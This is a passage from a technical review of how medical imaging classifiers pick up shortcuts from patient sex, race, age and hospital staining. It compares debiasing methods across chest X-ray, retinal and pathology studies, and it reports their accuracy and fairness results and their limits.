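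Adversarial training did much worse than rebalancing, possibly because the encoder was trained against only a linear sex classifier. A different kind of classifier could still identify the patient's sex 69% of the time.

Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The copying problem is another plausible reason. In their experiment with retinal scans, after training using MMD with rebalancing, the confounder could be predicted from the disease part 96% of the time, and the disease from the confounder part 80% of the time. We would expect this if the two parts held much the same information.

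### Why distance correlation needed rebalancing

Distance correlation had almost no effect alone but tied for the best result when combined with rebalancing. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict that could explain this. If a disease is more common in one group, accurate predictions carry information about the group. A representation that contains no information about the group therefore can't support perfect predictions.

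In these training data, 95% of men and 5% of women have an effusion. Suppose *z*₁ took one value for patients with an effusion and another for everyone else, and *z*₂ took one value for men and another for women. Every prediction would be right, but the distance correlation between the parts would be 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, so the penalty would push the network away from correct diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that if a classifier gives positive results equally often in two groups, its error rates in those groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 90 percentage points.

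After rebalancing, half of each sex has an effusion, so the same perfect network would have a distance correlation of zero. Batch size may also matter, because each batch of 50 films contained only two or three exceptions on average before rebalancing.

The mutual information penalty worked without rebalancing because it gave up some accuracy on films that follow the shortcut. In the 2024 version of the experiment, Müller and colleagues also tested held-out films with the same link between sex and fluid as the training data. On these, AUROC was 0.985 with ordinary training, 0.983 with distance correlation and 0.938 with mutual information. On the reversed test, mutual information scored highest at 0.877, followed by distance correlation at 0.534 and ordinary training at 0.458. A stronger distance correlation penalty might have produced a similar tradeoff. But the researchers chose among saved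 versions of the network by their loss on validation images that contained the shortcut, a practice Ross and colleagues had warned about.

Removing information about sex can also harm a model where sex is medically relevant. Breast cancer, for example, is much more common in women, so a model that returned positive results equally often for both sexes would be wrong. Petersen and colleagues add that a representation can be independent of sex on one dataset and not on another, because the patients differ.

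### Leakage and use

To measure leakage, Müller and Berens found each test film's 30 nearest neighbours in *z*₁, the part of the representation reserved for effusion, and predicted the patient's sex from the sex of the patients in those films. They used a test set in which sex and effusion were unrelated, because otherwise a correct diagnosis would have helped predict the patient's sex. After ordinary training, *z*₁ predicted sex more reliably (85%) than effusion (68%).

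Rebalancing alone left 67% leakage, compared with 54% for distance correlation with rebalancing, but their AUROCs were almost the same. As with the hospital signal in Compton and colleagues' networks, leaked information need not affect the diagnosis. Suppose *z*₁ has one number for signs of effusion and another for sex. Ordinary training gives both numbers weight in the effusion score. Rebalancing removes the benefit of using the second number, so its weight can fall to zero. A nearest-neighbour test can then still detect the patient's sex from *z*₁, even though the second number no longer affects the effusion score.

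*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained networks to detect effusion, with a second output that predicted age. They strengthened, weakened or reversed the gradients from the age output to vary how much information about age the networks encoded. They then compared networks from which age could be predicted equally well, to within about nine years. When the training data had no link between age and effusion, the networks' error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age. When the researchers had strengthened the link, the difference was 47% per decade. Only the networks trained on the biased data used age as a shortcut, even though both sets encoded age equally well.

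A patient's sex seems to be readable from almost any network. Glocker and colleagues could read it from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.90 using a network trained only on everyday photographs, which cannot have learned to use sex for diagnosis. They describe this kind of test as having perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues removed each of 24 patient characteristics from six pretrained networks' representations, then refitted simple classifiers for ten X-ray findings. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the average AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing it lowered that average by 0.018.

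A low leakage figure isn't conclusive either, as Fel and colleagues' bird photographs showed. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) erased sex from a chest X-ray network's representation with a method that targets linear traces. A linear classifier could then predict sex with an AUROC of only 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. The nearest-neighbour test is less likely to miss that much, since it isn't restricted to linear patterns and has only two numbers to search in *z*₁.

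Leakage could still cause problems if another hospital refitted the last layer on its own patients. If sex predicted effusion among those patients, the refitted layer could relearn the shortcut, because the representation would still encode sex.

### Retinal scans with a planted confounder

Müller and Berens repeated the comparison on retinal scans, with drusen as the diagnosis. Drusen are deposits under the retina that can be an early sign of macular degeneration. The confounder was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail, to imitate differences between scanners. The filter again matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images.

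| Training method | AUROC, reversed test | Leakage of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.97 | 53% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.93 | 96% |

Here, combining distance correlation with rebalancing had a clearer advantage over rebalancing alone. Its results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation below half a point, compared with nine points for rebalancing alone. The two methods that removed nearly all leakage had the highest scores, which suggests that removing the confounder from the representation can help. But MMD with rebalancing leaked the most and still scored slightly higher than rebalancing alone, so leakage would be a poor way to rank the methods.

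On the original test scans, which had no filter, every method scored 0.98 or 0.99, so a hospital with similar scans would have seen no benefit from any of the interventions.

### How strong the link has to be

Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the link in the training data from 70% to 98% and measured the gain over ordinary training on the same reversed test. For the retinal scans, gains appeared only when the link reached about 90%, and rose to as much as 40 to 50 points at 98%. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, where stroke thickness was the confounder, there was little to gain up to 85%, but the best methods gained 25 to 30 points at 98%.

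A 70% link multiplies the odds of disease by only 2.3, compared with 49 for a 98% link, so there is less to gain from removing the weaker link, as with weak artefacts in skin images. But how strong a link must be before removing it helps also depends on the confounder. For sex and effusion, several methods already helped at links of 70% to 85%.

Müller and Berens defend the 95% setting by pointing to a widely used collection of COVID-19 radiographs, in which nearly all the positive images came from one source. Links this strong are realistic when researchers merge collections from different hospitals, but less realistic between sex and effusion. In CheXpert's own test set, every method had the same AUROC whether or not the researchers removed the natural link between sex and effusion.

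None of the test films came from outside CheXpert, so the experiment can't show whether removing demographic information helps at other hospitals.

### Two confounders at once

Controlling one confounder can leave another in place. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) linked effusion to both sex and age in 90% of the training films. A mutual information penalty on only one of them gave 51.0% accuracy on the reversed test, about the same as guessing. MIMM-X, which penalises dependence on both, reached 70.4%. Rebalancing reached 70.3%, and this time sex was no easier to predict after rebalancing than after the penalty (54.9% and 54.8% accuracy).

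Fay and colleagues argue that rebalancing takes more computation because it enlarges the training set, by 224% in their experiment with brain scans. In Müller and Berens's experiment with X-rays, however, the rebalanced network needed fewer passes through the data and finished training in a third of the time. Rebalancing and the best penalty have now nearly tied in two benchmarks on CheXpert, although some of the same researchers worked on both MIMM-X and the 2024 study that led to the newer benchmark.

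Rebalancing and all the penalties can be used only if the confounder's value is known for every training image. Like CBDebug, rebalancing also requires at least a few exceptions to the spurious correlation.

### Learning from a specialist teacher

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, avoid both requirements by relying on a small set of clean images. They first train a "teacher" network on images selected to be free of the shortcut, typically 20% of the data. A "student" network then trains on the remaining, biased images, with a penalty for giving different probabilities from the teacher:

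*L*(diagnosis) + Σ KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move further apart. The sum covers the final output and several layers inside the network, each of which has a small classifier attached to produce its own probability.

Suppose a film shows a faint collapsed lung and an artefact that always accompanies the disease in the student's data. The teacher was trained on data without this link and gives the disease a 70% probability. If the student's final output and five inner layers all give the disease 99% because of the artefact, each KL term is 0.31 and the total loss is 1.86. If they all match the teacher at 70%, the total loss is 0.36, so the student gains little from using the artefact.

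The researchers tested this on 2,914 CheXpert films, half with pneumothorax and half normal. They added faint noise or a small square to every pneumothorax film in the student's training data. The table gives AUROCs on films without the added artefact, from CheXpert and from another hospital's collection, MIMIC-CXR.

| Artefact in training | Ordinary, CheXpert | Distilled, CheXpert | Ordinary, MIMIC-CXR | Distilled, MIMIC-CXR |
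|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.491 | 0.741 | 0.461 | 0.733 |
| Square, fixed position | 0.599 | 0.749 | 0.548 | 0.759 |
| Square, random position | 0.704 | 0.763 | 0.688 | 0.763 |

The MIMIC-CXR columns report a true external test, and distillation improved the results substantially. But a network trained in the ordinary way on films with no artefact scored 0.737 there, so most of the improvement again came from undoing the damage done by a planted shortcut. The student also had indirect access to clean films that the ordinary network lacked.

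Matching five inner layers as well as the final output, rather than the final output alone, raised the student's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.747 on test films where the fixed square appeared equally often with and without disease. Boland and colleagues found that networks trained on the noise became overconfident in their earliest layers, while those trained on the squares became overconfident only in later layers.

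The clean set can be small. A teacher trained on only 56 skin images still reduced the student's reliance on the artefact. The teacher can also be trained on films from another hospital, although one trained on about 400 films from MIMIC-CXR helped a CheXpert student less than one trained on about 140 films from CheXpert.

Selecting clean images is harder when nobody knows all the shortcuts. When Boland and colleagues added the noise or the fixed square to just 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax films, the student performed noticeably worse. A randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%. They therefore advise removing the most obvious signals first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. They have not yet tested the method on shortcuts based on patient demographics.

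## Race, sex and age in chest X-rays: does a correction survive the move to another hospital?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the KnoBo team) tested corrections like those in the previous section at other hospitals and on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The possible shortcuts were race, sex and age. The main outcome was fairness, meaning whether a network makes harmful errors equally often in different groups of patients.

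### Measuring encoding and fairness

Each network predicted one of four labels: effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, or "no finding", which marks a film without abnormalities. For each label and each of four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), the researchers trained networks in six ways, with 12 combinations of settings and three runs of each.

They measured demographic encoding much as Müller and Berens measured leakage, but with a linear classifier. A higher AUROC for predicting a demographic attribute means the network encodes it more strongly.

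The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of whichever error is more likely to delay treatment. For the three diseases, that is the false-negative rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the network misses. For "no finding", it is the false-positive rate, the share of ill patients whom the network labels healthy. The researchers compared patients aged 18–40 with those aged 80–100, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

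A network can have a fairness gap even if it gives every patient an accurate probability. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an enlarged heart, and a sign on the X-ray triples the odds. The probability for a patient with this sign is then 56% if older and 25% if younger. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the network flags the older patient but not the younger one. At a hospital where the disease is equally common at both ages, the network would still flag only the older patient, and its probabilities would be wrong.

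### Closing the gap in Boston

Ordinary training produced gaps for all four attributes, and some age gaps reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The table gives the correlations Yang and colleagues report; a correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
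|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.82 means that differences in encoding account for about two-thirds of the variation in the gap, while a correlation of 0.59 means they account for about a third. Judging by the published P values, each correlation was calculated from only 25 to 35 networks. The correlations also don't show that encoding caused the gaps, since a training setting such as the learning rate could affect both. Brown and colleagues varied the encoding deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence about cause.

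The researchers tried six methods: ordinary training, rebalancing, group DRO, two kinds of adversarial training (DANN and CDANN), and averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, which ignores patient groups. Adversarial training trains the network against a classifier that is trained to predict the attribute. DANN hides the attribute across all patients together, while CDANN hides it separately among patients with and without the disease.

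Several corrections worked well on Boston films not used in training. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients. Group DRO and DANN produced networks that closed this gap with a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues call a network "locally optimal" if no other network with at least the same AUROC has a smaller gap.

These corrections have drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. For "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The example of the two patients shows why, because a network that gives both the same score must give at least one of them the wrong probability. Fairer networks also had worse F1 scores and average precision for "no finding" and effusion.

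When the researchers rebalanced the test X-rays so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race, some gaps shrank but others remained large, so unequal prevalence was not the only cause.

The researchers repeated the Boston part of the study on skin and retinal images. On 32,259 ISIC images, the gaps were below two points, so there was little to correct. On 6,800 retinal photographs, the false-negative rate for retinopathy differed by 43 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only three points between men and women. Corrections again narrowed gaps while reducing AUROC only slightly. The researchers ran external tests only on the X-ray networks.

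### Accuracy transferred better than fairness

Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC on the external films, and this correlation was strong for all 16 combinations of label and attribute. The correlation describes how the networks ranked against each other, so it does not show that they were as accurate elsewhere as in Boston, or that any correction made them more accurate.

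The correlation suggests that demographic shortcuts contributed little to overall accuracy. If they had contributed as much as the marker at hospital A in the worked example, and the link had disappeared elsewhere, the best networks in Boston should have been among the worst at other hospitals. Müller and Berens's results on CheXpert's own test set also suggest that the contribution was small. However, the correlation could also arise because the same shortcuts work at the other hospitals.

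Fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three were positive but below 0.5, so a developer's fairness figures would have been a reasonable guide for another hospital in only half of the combinations.

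To find out where the new gaps came from, Yang and colleagues split each one into parts:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate

In one example, they trained a network on CheXpert to predict "no finding" and tested it on the Boston films. The share of ill patients whom the network called healthy differed between women and men by 0.1 points on CheXpert, which was not statistically significant, and by 3.2 points in Boston. That share rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men, so almost all of the new gap arose because the move harmed women more. A correction that only equalised the error rates on CheXpert would have had nothing to fix.

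The formula is true by definition, so it shows which group the move harmed but not why. The researchers also compared the hospitals' disease rates and images. For most groups of patients, they found statistically significant differences of every kind they tested, but they could not single out one as the cause.

Fairness gaps also depend on the alarm threshold, as the example with older and younger patients shows. The researchers chose thresholds separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score. If they also did this for the external datasets, a new hospital would need its own labelled films to reproduce the results.

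### Choosing a network for an unknown hospital

A developer usually must choose a network before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing that use only data from the training hospital. They considered only networks whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's, and compared each choice with the network that was fairest on the external data.

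Networks from which it was hardest to predict the patient's attributes had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap at the training hospital. Among the training methods compared, DANN came closest to the fairest possible choice. Both results suggest that fairness transfers better when a network encodes less demographic information. One plausible reason is that such a network is less able to learn how common a disease is in each group at the training hospital, and those rates may differ elsewhere.

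These averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute. CheXpert supplies 16 of them and is the only external dataset that records race. All eight combinations that involve race therefore come from a single move, from Boston to Stanford.

The evidence is also weaker than the P values suggest, although DANN's advantage over ordinary training may be real. The researchers report P = 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for that comparison, but the rank-sum test they used cannot give a value below about 10⁻²⁴ when each method has 42 results. They seem to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of those results, in which case more resampling would have made P even smaller without any new data.

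A network can also narrow the gap between groups by getting worse for the group it used to classify most accurately, so a small gap does not guarantee a low error rate. Yang and colleagues warn of this "leveling down" and recommend that hospitals keep monitoring overall accuracy and each group's results after they install a model.

### Removing race from selected layers

A method from Mayo Clinic and its partners produced larger gains at external sites, this time in accuracy. *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) described an early version, which used adversarial training to reduce racial disparities in networks for chest X-rays and mammograms. *Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) added CAVs to find the layers that represent race. The method then fine-tunes the network only up to those layers, because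 retraining all of it can reduce its accuracy in detecting disease.

| Images | Original network | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, external | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Mammograms, external | 0.80 | – | 0.86 |

These figures are average AUROCs. The mammogram result is notable because the debiasing used data from white, Black and Asian patients, while the external patients were mainly Hispanic. In the chest X-ray comparison, standard fine-tuning used data from the external setting, but the adversarial method used only internal data.

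Race is unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gain on chest X-rays. The original network was only slightly better than guessing, and standard fine-tuning, which does not try to remove race, recovered 24 of the 30 points. So most of the failure probably came from other differences between the hospitals. The adversarial method may have removed some of those too, if they were linked to race in the training data. Average AUROC also does not measure whether errors became more equal between groups.

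### Distorting the images

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried to make demographic information harder for a model to learn, without using demographic labels themselves. They rotated 194,359 MIMIC-CXR films by up to 90°, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size, and bent them as a fisheye lens would.

Networks trained directly to recognise race did much worse on distorted films. The AUROC for identifying Black patients, for example, fell from 0.954 to 0.826. The AUROC for recognising sex hardly changed, falling from 0.992 to 0.986, and the average AUROC for diagnosis fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

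The table gives the average difference in diagnostic error rates between groups, over ten findings.

| Attribute | Ordinary images | Distorted images in training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.055 | 0.052 | −5% |
| Age | 0.208 | 0.179 | −14% |
| Sex | 0.027 | 0.021 | −22% |

The intervals around these figures are too wide to establish an improvement. For race, the interval runs from 0.010 to 0.100 before and from 0.007 to 0.097 after. Differences in AUROC between age groups and between the sexes grew slightly.

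The pattern doesn't fit the proposed explanation well. The distortions barely hid sex and hid race much better, yet the sex disparity fell by the largest percentage and the race disparity by the smallest. If the reductions are real, some may come from the general benefits of more varied training images.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the work on CheXpert, the networks also encoded less demographic information. This supports the effect on encoding, but it does not show that a smaller fairness gap would survive a move from Boston to Stanford. A practical advantage of the method is that a hospital can apply it to a finished model by averaging the predictions for 12 distorted copies of each film. In Boston this lowered the race disparity to 0.047, again with a wide interval.

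### When removing demographic information does harm

All these methods assume that a diagnosis should depend less on who the patient is. But Yang and colleagues themselves say that when an attribute directly affects the risk of disease, as sex does in breast cancer, a model's reliance on it should match its true causal effect rather than fall to zero.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call the removal of demographic information "effective" if an ordinary network would have used that information, and "harmless" if it loses nothing useful for predicting the test labels. An ideal ordinary network uses demographic information only if it helps predict the training labels. If the test data come from the same source, the information helps there too, so removing it must lose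 something useful. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the link between demographic group and label disappears in the test data.

This explains why removal often fails to improve accuracy in standard tests, but not whether it helps at a new hospital. That depends on why the groups differ. Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that no method can determine the reason from the images and labels alone, so someone who knows the setting must decide which differences a model should keep.

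The strongest challenge comes from *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), which develops the argument by Petersen and colleagues from the previous section. It shows that completely removing demographic information can create a fairness gap where none existed. In the earlier example, 30% of a hospital's older patients and 10% of its younger patients have an enlarged heart. A network that identifies every case correctly has no gap in false-negative rates. If its representation is then made to have the same distribution in both age groups, it must flag the same share of each, say 20%. Among 100 older patients, it misses at least ten of the 30 who are ill. Among 100 younger patients, it can still find all ten who are ill, but only by also raising ten false alarms. If it does, the gap in false-negative rates is at least 33 points.

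CDANN's goal avoids this problem. It requires the representation to have the same distribution among older and younger patients who have the disease, and again among those who don't, so the network can still flag older patients more often overall. Parikh and colleagues prove that this property leads to equal error rates in the two groups. Unlike DANN's property, it also holds after a move to a hospital with different disease rates, as long as ill patients in each group look the same on X-ray at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients.

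CDANN's goal has a weakness too. If one group tends to reach hospital with more severe disease, the network has to represent that group's severe cases the same way as the other group's milder ones.

Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on CheXpert, after removing half of the women with each disease to make prevalence less equal between the sexes. The table shows the results of the method that removed the most information. The error-rate gap is the difference in error rate between men and women, and the calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the network misjudges average risk.

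| Disease and training | AUROC | AUROC for predicting sex | Error-rate gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sex hidden within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
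| Sex hidden within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Overall, hiding sex on these chest X-rays halved or nearly halved the error-rate gap and lowered AUROC by only one point, but it made calibration worse. The clearest example of removal creating unequal errors comes from a non-medical tabular dataset, where the error-rate gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The proof holds for complete removal, but removal on the X-rays was incomplete, since a classifier could still predict sex better than chance.

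This may also explain why DANN did best in Yang and colleagues' external tests, although the theory favours CDANN. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because their methods failed to remove all the demographic information. They advise keeping only as much of it as accurate and fair predictions require. They accept that all the ordinary networks in their experiments encoded more than this, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether to remove it all.

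Strong encoding is also a concern when labels are biased. In experiments that Jones and Glocker describe, researchers relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. The networks' accuracy fell significantly only when the group was easy to recognise from the image, with an AUROC above 0.9. Otherwise, the networks had to treat both groups alike, and the correct labels in one group largely made up for the errors in the other. Networks can recognise age, race and sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.9, but in one set of retinal photographs the AUROC for sex is only 0.64. A hospital that checked fairness against the same faulty labels would not detect the fall in accuracy.

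### Evidence from newer models

The problem persists in large pretrained models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model on five public chest X-ray datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these gaps were larger than those among board-certified radiologists. New methods for removing demographic information continue to appear. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for example, reports better fairness on four CheXpert tasks.

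Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether removal helps. Askari and Golnari erased linear traces of sex, race and age from two pretrained networks' representations of CheXpert X-rays. They compared how often ill patients under 40 and ill patients in the largest age group got a "no finding" result. Erasure cut the gap between the two groups from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points in one network and from 13.6 to 10.1 in the other, and lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. For patients aged 80 and over, however, the first network's gap reversed, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them.

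Kim and colleagues, who compared the 24 patient characteristics discussed in the previous section, removed information about age, heart failure and irregular heartbeat together from representations of MIMIC-CXR films. The average AUROC fell by 0.026, but the differences in AUROC between age groups and between the sexes did not shrink. Differences in AUROC between racial groups averaged 0.069, while removing information about race changed the overall AUROC by only 0.0015. Kim and colleagues conclude that the racial differences follow how common each finding is in each group rather than how much the predictions depend on race.

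The two results are compatible because the studies measure fairness differently. If a network adds the same amount to every older patient's score, it misses fewer ill older patients at a fixed threshold, but the ranking among older patients stays the same. Removing age can therefore narrow a gap in error rates without changing the AUROC within any age group. Yang and colleagues also measured error rates, so Kim and colleagues' result does not contradict theirs.

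Neither 2026 study corrected a model at one hospital and tested it at another. Askari and Golnari also trained classifiers on NIH X-rays, where the gaps between groups were smaller and followed a different pattern. These classifiers performed better on patients aged 60–80 than on those aged 40–60. Askari and Golnari therefore did not pool the fairness results from the two collections. Kim and colleagues could not repeat their full analysis elsewhere because they found no other public chest X-ray collection linked to records of patients' other illnesses.

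## Tissue slides: removing the hospital's signature from pathology models

The appearance of a tissue slide depends partly on the laboratory that prepared it. Technicians cut a very thin slice of tissue, dye it and scan it. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. Laboratories differ in their reagents, slice thickness and scanners, so the same tumour can look pale in one hospital's images and dark in another's.

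Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied these differences in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*. They cut 30 slices from each of 14 tumours, all of different types, and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. They then scanned the slides on three machines. When they measured the dye colours, the images grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory.

Most new pathology classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large network that turns small patches of a slide into latent representations. Developers train it on millions of unlabelled patches, then fit a small classifier on top for each diagnosis. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains why these representations capture the hospital's signature. Without labels, training rewards the network for capturing any structure that recurs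 in the images, and a laboratory's tint recurs as reliably as the shape of a nucleus. One common method trains the network to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. Those crops share a tint, so encoding the tint helps the network match them.

A hospital's signature becomes a shortcut for a classifier when one hospital supplies mostly cancers and another mostly benign tissue. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

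### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a way to measure how strongly the signature shapes a representation. For each patch, they find the *k* = 50 patches with the most similar representations and compute

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

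with both counts summed over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences the arrangement more than hospital does.

Ten models were tested on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five sources of tissue. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the source of a patch from Phikon-v2's representation 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

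de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. For each error, they looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong type. If hospital played no part, 20% of these would come from the same hospital as the patch. With Phikon-v2, the figure for the closest ones was over 95%. This is evidence that the signature causes errors, although a nearest-neighbour classifier is an easy victim. It has to use every number in the representation, whereas a trained layer can learn to give some of them no weight.

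Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 models and built a benchmark called PathoROB, with tissue of 28 kinds from 34 hospitals. They also changed the index. It now ignores neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither, and takes the share

*R* = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

where *SO* counts neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and *OS* counts neighbours with other biology from the same hospital.

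Suppose a cancer patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancer, hospital A | 4 |
| Cancer, another hospital | 2 |
| Normal, hospital A | 3 |
| Normal, another hospital | 1 |

Six neighbours are cancers and seven come from hospital A, so the first index is 6/7 = 0.86. The second is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. The first index is above 1, and the second above 0.5, exactly when *SO* exceeds *OS*, so both values here mean that hospital has the stronger influence. But the scales are different, so with 40 cancers from hospital A instead of four, the first index would rise to 42/43 = 0.98, while the second would stay at 0.40.

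*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, out of a maximum of 1. The top score is much better than UNI2-h's 0.93 on the older index, although the number is lower. A score of 0.877 means that *SO* neighbours outnumber *OS* neighbours by about seven to one, while 0.93 on the older index means that the hospital signal is still the stronger one.

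An average over datasets can also hide a near-total failure. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47 across PathoROB's three datasets, but it scores 0.62 and 0.77 on two of them and 0.019 on the third, Camelyon, which contains lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. On Camelyon, about 50 neighbours match only the hospital for each one that matches only the biology.

Grisi and colleagues found a further problem with the Camelyon scores. Most patches there have only neighbours of the same tissue type from the same hospital, so they contribute nothing to the index. The score uses only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model, and the patches used differ between models. Their alternative searches beyond these neighbours and gives a patch a positive score if the nearest patches of the same tissue type from other hospitals are closer than the nearest patches of the other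 tissue type from its own hospital. By this measure, hospital still mattered more than tissue type for some patches in every model, from 9% in GenBio-PathFM to 99% in Hibou-L.

They also tested DINOv2, a network trained on everyday photographs. It scored 0.561 on the Camelyon index, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all of them at separating tumour from normal tissue. Training on tissue images therefore made models better at recognising cancer, but in many of them it also made the hospital's signature more prominent.

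More training data seems to help. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between the size of a model's training set and its robustness in PathoROB. *Atlas 2* (2026) used 5.5 million slides from three institutions, and BIFOLD says the model achieves state-of-the-art robustness on the benchmark. Aignostics, the company behind the model, also helped create the benchmark.

### When the signature harms a diagnosis

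A hospital signature in a model's representation does not always cause errors, just as encoding patient sex did not always cause them in chest X-ray models. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, trained classifiers on ten foundation models and held out one hospital or one scanner at a time. All ten distinguished bowel cancer from benign tissue almost perfectly in a set of 499 slides, even on the held-out sources. Accuracy fell when the task was to sort breast tissue into four types, and it fell more on an unseen scanner than at an unseen hospital. Most of the loss came from confusing kinds of epithelium, the tissue in which breast cancers arise. An obvious tumour apparently provides enough evidence to outweigh a change in the slide's appearance, but a finer distinction may not.

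Individual slides have signatures too. Ebbert and Della Corte tested how well seven models could place patches from nine prostate slides, each from a different patient, on a scale of cancer severity. A classifier identified the slide a patch came from at least 81% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The model that encoded the slide most strongly, HistoEncoder, was also the most accurate on slides left out of training (59.7%, against 47.2% for Virchow2). HistoEncoder was trained only on prostate tissue, which may have helped it encode both slide identity and cancer severity. Nine slides are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to choose a model only because it encodes little about a patch's source.

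### Correcting the colours

The oldest remedy, stain normalisation, changes the image before it reaches the network. Software estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains, then recolours the image as if a reference laboratory had stained it. If a laboratory's haematoxylin comes out at 80% of the reference strength, a nucleus that should measure 0.50 measures 0.40, and dividing by 0.8 brings it back to 0.50.

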